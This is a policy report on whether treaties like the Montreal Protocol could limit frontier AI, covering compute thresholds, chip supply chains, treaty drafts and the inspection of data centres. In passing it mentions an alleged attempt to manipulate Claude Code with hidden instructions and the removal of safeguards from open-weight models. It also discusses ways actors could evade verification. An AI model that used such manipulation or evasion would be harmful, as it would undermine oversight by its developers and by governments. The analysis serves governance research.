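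To see why the two kinds of threshold diverge, suppose that the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and that this figure grows fivefold each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020. Suppose also that 15 models a year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | A tenth of it (FLOP) | New models above the moving threshold | Minimum total above 10^26 since the start of 2026 |
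|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 | – |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 15 | 15 |
| 2027 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 15 | 30 |
| 2028 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 15 | 45 |

From 2026 the moving threshold is higher than the fixed threshold of 10^26, so the fixed count includes every model that passes the moving threshold as well as those that fall between the two. At the low end of the published forecast, the fixed count reaches 45 by the end of 2028. By 2028 the two thresholds are a factor of 62 apart, so many smaller developers could have models between them.

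The moving count stays small partly because its threshold rises with the largest training run, but it could still grow. In Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario, where many investors expect huge profits from AI, 56 models come within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, compared with three in its most conservative scenario.

There are also fewer firms than models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If each firm near the frontier trains two models a year, 15 models in a year would come from seven or eight firms.

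Which threshold is better depends on the danger. If the worry is that the newest models will do something nobody has seen before, the relevant producers are those near the frontier, and they may stay few. If the worry is a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, every producer of a model with that ability counts, even if the model is far behind the newest ones, and the number of firms that can build one will keep rising.

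### Data centres and chip suppliers

AI's closest equivalent to a chemical plant is the data centre, where firms train and run their models. Epoch AI's dataset of large computing clusters has more than 500 entries, but few are close to the largest in size. The biggest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It cost about $35 billion and draws about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

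Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Firms that own no large data centre can rent computing power from those that do, so there are more developers than major owners.

The supply chain behind these buildings is narrower still at some stages.

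| Stage | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia is the largest; others include AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them; Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC are smaller or less advanced |
| Making extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns | ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller |
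| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it |

The number of producers therefore depends on the stage of production as well as on the threshold. Dozens of firms train large models, but only one sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, so some proposals for AI treaties focus on suppliers.

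### Why the largest training runs stay few

Epoch AI forecasts that spending on the largest computing cluster will grow about threefold a year, to $200 billion by 2030. In the aggressive scenario it reaches $1 trillion, and in the conservative one it levels off at $30 billion, which is still an amount that few companies could pay.

Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes some of the best open-weight models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. A $35 billion data centre would cost more than 300 times that. But investors can quickly change what a company can afford. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

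Power stations and chip factories take time to build, even when money is available. Epoch AI's forecasters lowered their assumptions about investment because their projected training runs would together have needed so much electricity in 2030. They expect shortages of power and chips to slow the growth of the largest clusters after 2030. Advanced chips also need high-bandwidth memory. Three firms make nearly all of it, so a production problem at one can limit how many AI chips Nvidia and its rivals can complete.

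US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China are an extra constraint on Chinese firms. The German broadcaster DW reports that they responded by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. The controls may have reduced the number of Chinese firms at the frontier while encouraging a larger number to stay just behind it.

### Cheaper training and new chips

A firm can avoid most of these costs by building something slightly less advanced. Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that a training run lasts 90 days. One chip then contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At New Carlisle's cost of about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, the hardware for three runs would be:

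| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate cost to build |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP) | 1,900 | $93 million |
| The EU threshold (10^25 FLOP) | 3,200 | $160 million |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 160,000 | $8 billion |

These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, though a firm that rents its chips for three months would pay much less. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford $160 million.

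Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, it scores 148.2 on the capabilities index, about the same as Grok 4's 147.4. Moonshot reached that level six months after Grok 4, with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4's training may have been unusually inefficient, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for the model speculative. But GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, also used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5.

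Developers learn to get more from each operation through better data, better training methods and designs that use only part of the model at a time, so a compute threshold can miss capable models. The European threshold covers Aramco's model and Inflection-2, an American model from 2023. It does not cover Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points more than the original GPT-4, or two other strong Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7.

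New chip suppliers could allow more firms to produce frontier AI. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, one of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, on its own chips. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, and Gul writes that it was among OpenRouter's three most popular models by the end of the month. This shows that a newcomer can train a useful model without American hardware, though not that Chinese chips match Nvidia's or that China can make enough of them.

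### Distillation and the American accusation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include the intermediate reasoning are especially valuable because they show how to reach the result. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, but it can skip much of the expensive trial and error that produced the stronger one.

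On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of doing this on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) summarises the accusation against each.

| Firm | What the agencies accuse it of |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
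| Moonshot AI | Collecting millions of questions and answers from Claude and GPT, starting in mid-2025, to build Kimi |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and training data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

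According to the agencies, the firms opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers, which hid the requests' origin. In some prompts, the firms asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can reveal what its developer keeps hidden. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy. The agencies also wrote that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they did not accuse the government of directing it.

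China rejected the accusation the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry instead called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) add that the agencies published no evidence, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

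The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts. The American accusation is detailed and matches earlier complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see who uses their models but also compete with the firms they accuse. Outsiders can't judge how much distillation contributed. Moonshot could have taken millions of exchanges from Claude and still owe most of Kimi's low training cost to its own engineers.

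US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that China can "never get ahead" by distilling American models. This is plausible for a firm that only distils, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. Distillation is therefore more likely to add producers just behind the frontier than at the frontier. If the leading firms slowed down, firms that rely on distilling their models would presumably slow down too, but firms with their own research could catch up.

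### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished model without having to train it. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI trade secrets. A rival can use a model immediately if it has the stolen weights, and can use stolen designs to help build its own systems. Neither gives it the staff or computers to train the next model.

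### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two gaps overlap. Most estimates of the gap in 2026 are between four and eight months.

| Source and period | Models | Time behind comparable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
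| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking ability |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |

CAISI directly measured how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the frontier. For GLM-5.2, the table uses the time since the release of similar models, GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models is how far they are behind the best closed models, nearly all of which are American.

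Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global reports 2.7 per cent from the Stanford index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. A percentage depends heavily on which tests it includes, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
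|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building software attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

All the leading models score well on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a gap. On the two harder tests, GLM-5.2 scored at most about half as much as the best American model. The lag in months is more informative because it compares a model with what American firms could do at an earlier date.

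The gap may have changed since the summer. In July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, whose early results were close to the frontier, though Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that first benchmarks can overstate how well a model does real work. In late November Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens, these causes will be difficult to separate.

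### Making, copying and running a model

Only a firm that trains a model is its producer in the sense used for CFCs, but many more organisations can copy or run one. For example, CAISI, an American government agency, downloaded the weights of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers to test it. The American companies Fireworks and Together sell access to Kimi and GLM models that they did not train.

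Some firms fall between these groups because they modify somebody else's model, for example by training it further on medical records. Epoch AI leaves such variants out of its counts and treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. This keeps the count manageable, but a variant can be more dangerous than the original. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

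Open-weight release therefore adds far more users than producers, and adds them all at once. In December 2025 only a few American companies offered models as capable as GPT-5.2, and each could cut off its own customers. Six months later anyone with suitable computers could download a model of similar ability. Computing requirements are also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level.

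Governments have little time to react to a new model before its weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined its hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), but a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Closing the plants that made CFC-11 would eventually have stopped foam makers too, because they needed fresh CFC-11 for every batch, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using and copying it even if its producer shuts down.

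## Limiting AI through its suppliers, as Montreal limited CFCs

Because nobody can recall a downloaded model, most proposals for an AI treaty would act earlier, on the training run or the chips it needs. Advanced chips resemble CFCs more than models do. Few companies can make them, nobody can copy one like a file, and customers have to keep buying because older chips fall behind within a few years. But besides having few suppliers, the Montreal Protocol needed a quantity to cap, a penalty for countries that stayed out, money for latecomers and substitutes for the producers to sell.

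### A quantity to cap

Most drafts limit training compute, but at different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which set a numerical limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts the limit at 10^25, and proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre put it at 10^27.

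The choice of limit matters a great deal. A limit of 10^24 would have made Kimi K2.5 illegal, because its training run was nearly six times that size, while one of 10^27 would have allowed a run twice the size of Grok 4's.

Outsiders can't see how many computing operations a company has performed, so several drafts limit chips as well. They measure different chips in a common unit, usually the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, much as the Montreal Protocol measured different chemicals in equivalent tonnes of CFC-11.

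Montreal's limits applied to each country's total production. A limit of 10^24 FLOP applies to each training run separately, so a company could train a hundred models just below it. The equivalent rule for CFCs would have restricted the size of each factory but not the number of factories. A per-run limit makes sense if the danger comes from a single very capable model, whereas damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions.

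### Chips only for states that accept safeguards

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would penalize outsiders as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). The treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Belfield's agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that met standards for large training runs. A new International AI Agency would set these standards and monitor whether governments enforce them.

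The agreement would count chips rather than training runs. Each advanced chip would have a unique number, and companies would report to a registry whenever it changed hands, from the factory until it was destroyed. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth and last phase. Ordinary computer users would hardly notice, since fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips are this advanced.

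The exporting states would enforce the limits. The important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already cooperate on American export controls. If these states refused to let them sell to a firm, the firm would soon stop being competitive because it couldn't replace its chips.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would give people a reason to smuggle chips, and that buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a rule that allows only some states to have the technology. China would probably stay out of the agency at first. Belfield replies that American export controls already deny China these chips, and the agreement would at least offer it a way to get them.

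Technology is another obstacle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield's plan and several others depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that don't yet work well enough for governments to rely on.

### Treaties that cap training

Belfield would regulate the largest training runs, while Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban them. Scher's group wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until developers know how to make it safe. They think it could otherwise cause human extinction.

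The draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24. Because many models above the limit are already public, it also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Owners would have 120 days to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

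A council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips and approve training runs. Each government would enforce the limits on its own territory, as governments did for CFCs. The precedent the draft cites for controlling private companies is the American law that banned ozone-depleting substances after Montreal.

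The draft most resembles the Montreal Protocol in its rules for chip factories. Only monitored factories could make AI chips, and the council could limit how many they made each year. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, complicates this because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets international inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

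Other drafts assign enforcement differently. The earlier proposal *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* calls for negotiations to create an international agency. The treaty summarised in the forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if they found unacceptable risks.

Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also begins with a deal between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of its contributors, explains that both governments would order chip companies, including China's Huawei and SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. They would also move nearly all existing chips to data centres that the other side could audit. Companies would continue to train models below a capability limit that the two governments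 would raise together.

### Permits that firms can trade

China let its CFC makers trade production quotas. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a similar system for large training runs. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute those runs could use in a given period, and auction permits that companies could resell.

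Companies with better safeguards would need fewer permits. Suppose the yearly cap is 10^27 FLOP and two companies each plan a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Evaluators give the first company a risk multiplier of 0.5, so it needs permits for 2 × 10^26. The second gets a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs permits for 6 × 10^26. If the second company matched the first's safeguards, it could cut its permit costs by two-thirds.

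Montreal uses the same arithmetic to weight chemicals by their ozone-depleting potential. Chemists can work out how much ozone a chemical destroys, but a model's risk multiplier would depend partly on judgement, and a company would have a lot of money at stake in the result. Christoph proposes enforcing the system through random audits and escalating penalties, and expects some companies to split up their training runs to stay below the threshold.

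Under Plan A, companies would bid for permits to build AI chips or robots, and governments would pay the proceeds to their citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital, but one that is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. The production cap is loose by Montreal's standards, since it would let output quadruple every year. Even so, *plan a by ai 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

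*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes limiting only the computing that companies use to run models for consumers. That could save electricity, but because the limit wouldn't cover training, it wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Sales of advanced chips to states without safeguards | Exporting states, guided by a new agency |
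| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The size of each training run, and chip production if the council chooses | Member governments and a technical body under a US–Chinese council |
| Plan A (*Introducing Plan A*) | Models' capabilities and the growth of chip production | The United States and China, auditing each other |
| Risk-weighted permits (Christoph) | Total compute for high-stakes training runs | A regulator, through random audits |

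### The argument over Montreal as a model

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, the speaker cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. The main argument for the comparison is that production is concentrated in a few companies. Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three, which also makes them much more concentrated than CFC production was.

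Tom Dlal started an online discussion on the Montreal Protocol's anniversary in 2024. One commenter dismissed Montreal as "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, few plants and simple substitutes. Another replied that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of leading developers in one country, and that pausing them for a while wouldn't be very hard.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages besides a small number of producers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's success to clear science, available alternatives and financial help for developing countries. It predicts that AI will be harder to govern because the technology moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately. Montreal looks easier in hindsight than it did in 1987, when DuPont could not yet mass-produce its substitutes. But DuPont's chemists knew they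 needed a chemical that would cool a refrigerator and do less harm to ozone, while AI researchers don't agree on how to make a very capable model safe or how to tell whether they have succeeded.

**Substitute products.** *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites the switch from CFCs to safer chemicals as a precedent for putting advanced AI under international control. For AI companies, the nearest equivalents to those chemicals would be their existing models and specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. The draft treaty would allow these, and they could be quite profitable. A cap on training would protect today's best models from better competitors, and a cap on chips would raise chip prices, as scarcity raised the price of CFCs. Governments could also win companies over by giving them permits for free, but this would leave no auction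 money for anyone else.

However, DuPont earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on AI, and their investors are paying for better future models. Google and Amazon have other businesses, so they could accept a cap more easily. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against limits, partly because they choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty, so the two works are not independent.

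**Copies.** A model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. According to Barnett, no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Limits on chips can therefore prevent such models but can hardly remove them once they exist. The usual reply is that governments should act before anyone trains one. But they would then have to accept the costs before seeing the harm, whereas the ozone hole had already appeared when they signed the Montreal Protocol.

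**The value of being ahead.** Many governments want to lead in AI, whereas none cared about leading in CFCs. In the earlier example with ten states, a state gained 7 by leaving the full coalition, so a penalty of 7 was enough to keep it in. If being the only state to continue were worth another 10, the penalty would have to be 17.

*Introducing Plan A* replies that China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would have to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their treaty. Rich countries paid latecomers under Montreal, but in an AI deal America's main concession to China would be the loss of this lead. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI models and a share of the wealth they create.

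An American president might accept this if AI seemed more dangerous than China. Sunstein argued that American CFC cuts would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined, but the United States could not solve the AI problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that after an American pause, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

An AI treaty may also be able to tolerate much less cheating than the Montreal Protocol. The hidden CFC-11 production after 2012 did little damage to the ozone layer. If a single secret training run could cause a catastrophe, stopping 99 out of 100 such runs might not be enough. For lesser dangers, such as more frequent cyberattacks, reducing the number of capable developers would still help.

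### If a second chip supply chain matures

New suppliers would weaken Belfield's agreement most. In 2024 Belfield thought China would need years, if not decades, to make its own advanced chips, but Chinese firms have since trained useful models on domestic ones. If China could also make enough for export, a country that the American allies refused to supply could buy chips from China instead, and the refusal would have little effect on it.

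The American government has already tried to act before this could happen. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group interprets the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework as an attempt to tie other countries to American technology and standards before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. But restrictions may also speed up that alternative by giving Chinese chip makers more customers. Montreal's export ban was similarly weak against countries that could build their own CFC plants.

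A treaty that included China could work better, since monitors would be in Chinese chip factories too. The danger would then be a new supply chain in a country outside the treaty, or in a member that later left. The draft treaty therefore normally allows members to sell chips to one another but requires both the United States and China to approve sales of chip-making equipment. Barnett advises governments to start now by allowing such equipment only into countries likely to accept verification later.

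Permits would work only where the regulator had authority over both supply chains. If American companies had to buy permits and Chinese ones did not, some training would probably move to China.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what members should do if an outsider obtained enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice. They could then start to respond before the outsider caught up. But a member that wanted to break out for its own reasons would also have to wait only four months.

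### If dangerous training gets cheaper

The same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from three to 60.

Suppose that a dangerous ability now requires a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches the limit after log(10)/log(r) years. It takes three times as long to fall to 10^22 FLOP, below which the treaty requires no approval.

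| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Factor of 10 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Factor of 60 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

At that point, 16 H100s could train the model in about a week, and the treaty would let anyone own that many without monitoring. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett warns that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

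Tradable permits would lose their effect unless the regulator kept lowering the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three a year, the regulator would have to cut a cap of 10^27 FLOP to about 10^25 within roughly four years to hold capability steady. Under Belfield's agreement, countries refused new chips could do more with the ones they already had or could smuggle in, so the registry would have to track ever smaller sales.

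Plan A doesn't expect its deal to last more than a few decades, and aims to use that time to make AI safe. It estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, nearly twice the number needed for a 90-day training run on the scale of Grok 4. Plan A calculates that a secret project using the missing chips would still take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but more efficient training would shorten that time.

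Ordinary computers could eventually become a problem too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that a government could hardly gather 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers for a training project in secret. But if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A's designers suggest capping it through tradable permits, redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. Either rule would apply to chipmakers, so governments would not have to monitor everyone who owns a computer.

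## Declaring and inspecting AI facilities, as the chemical convention does

Limits on suppliers mainly affect new chips. Companies and governments already own about 20 million advanced AI chips, and a treaty covering them would have to establish where they are and what their owners use them for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention works even where harmful uses resemble legitimate ones and violators can easily hide production. Syria's hidden weapons contradict the point about concealment, but governments could adapt the Convention's rules for declared plants to data centres fairly easily.

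### Sorting data centres by size

The Convention sorts plants by the danger of their chemicals and by tonnage. An AI treaty could sort data centres by computing capacity. Capacity is a better guide to risk than tonnage because the owner of a large AI cluster, unlike the owner of a huge urea plant, can switch to different work just by changing the software.

Some proposals already limit computing capacity. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Miotti's proposal requires a licence above 10^17 operations a second and bans anything above 10^19. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher, at 10^18 and 10^20. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the four limits correspond to roughly 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The table uses these limits as boundaries for an illustrative system, with duties modelled on the Convention's.

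| Capacity in H100s | Approximate power | What the operator declares | Who checks | Closest chemical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Under 0.1 MW | Nothing | Nobody | A plant below the reporting threshold |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 MW | Owner, address and number of chips | National authority, from records | Small amounts that Britain adds up into national totals |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 MW | Also main uses and largest customers | International inspectors, at random | OCPF |
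| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 to 100 MW | Also each large training run, in advance | Remote monitoring and regular inspections | Schedule 2 plant |
| Over 100,000 | Over 100 MW | The same, in more detail | Remote monitoring and resident inspectors | Schedule 1 facility |

The number of sites depends heavily on where inspections begin. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Many of these contain no AI chips, though the estimate probably misses some large sites in China. If inspectors made 137 random visits a year, as the OPCW did to OCPFs in 2024, the chances would be:

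| Sites open to inspection | Number | Chance of a visit within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 66% to over 99% |
| OCPFs, for comparison | About 4,000 | 29% |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 4% to 13% |

The number of AI firms matters less in this system than the number of sites. A start-up that rents chips from Amazon adds a producer but no data centre. Inspectors could therefore cope with many more firms, as long as dangerous training still required a large site.

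### From the declaration to the inspection

A company running a data centre with 20,000 H100s would declare the site's location and owner, the chips' serial numbers and its planned training runs to a national authority, just as a British chemical company makes its own declarations to one.

The authority can compare the declared number of chips with sales records, which Scher and colleagues expect manufacturers and distributors to have for the past few years. It can also check the electricity supply. One H100 uses 700 watts, and with cooling and other equipment the whole site needs about 20 MW. If the company had declared only 5,000 chips, that much power use would justify a visit.

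The authority could then compare the declared work with what the chips can do, much as a chemical inspector compares an ink maker's purchases with its sales. In 90 days, 20,000 H100s can perform about 6.2 × 10^25 useful operations. If the company declares 4 × 10^25 for a training run and 1.6 × 10^25 for running models for customers, about a tenth of the total, 6 × 10^24, remains unexplained. That is slightly more than Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

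The gap may be due to poor efficiency. It disappears if the chips average 36 per cent of their top speed instead of the 40 per cent used in the calculation. Inspectors would need accurate measurements from inside the data centre to tell poor efficiency from a secret training run.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to get such evidence when a project uses thousands of chips for months.

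| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A log of what each chip did | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
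| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Other countries can't easily check it |

The closest equivalent to taking a chemical sample would be to rerun part of a declared training run on trusted computers and compare the results. A false declaration should produce a mismatch, unless the company has designed its code and data to fool the test. Inspectors might need to see very little in person. Belfield suggests they could just check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

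Governments would need little preparation to start using the three methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that serious effort could make data-centre verification possible within a few years. One version would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with confidential calculations. Barnett suggests that if monitoring failed, governments could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they were off, but the governments would lose the income from running existing models.

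Even a perfect inspection of the chips wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats finding chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming the results of safety tests as three separate goals. It uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for safety because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write the ideal rule.

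### Finding sites that nobody declared

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how this changes with size.

| Size in H100s | Cooling equipment | How easily it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to equipment on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
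| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | The whole facility fits in a 12-metre container |

A program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the result fits the physical evidence. Electricity records have the same limitation, because a 10 MW site stands out by using a lot of power day and night, while a 0.1 MW site is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

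Sales records can reveal who owns AI chips more easily than where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million untraced. Those would be enough for six training runs on the scale of Grok 4, if someone could gather them without attracting attention.

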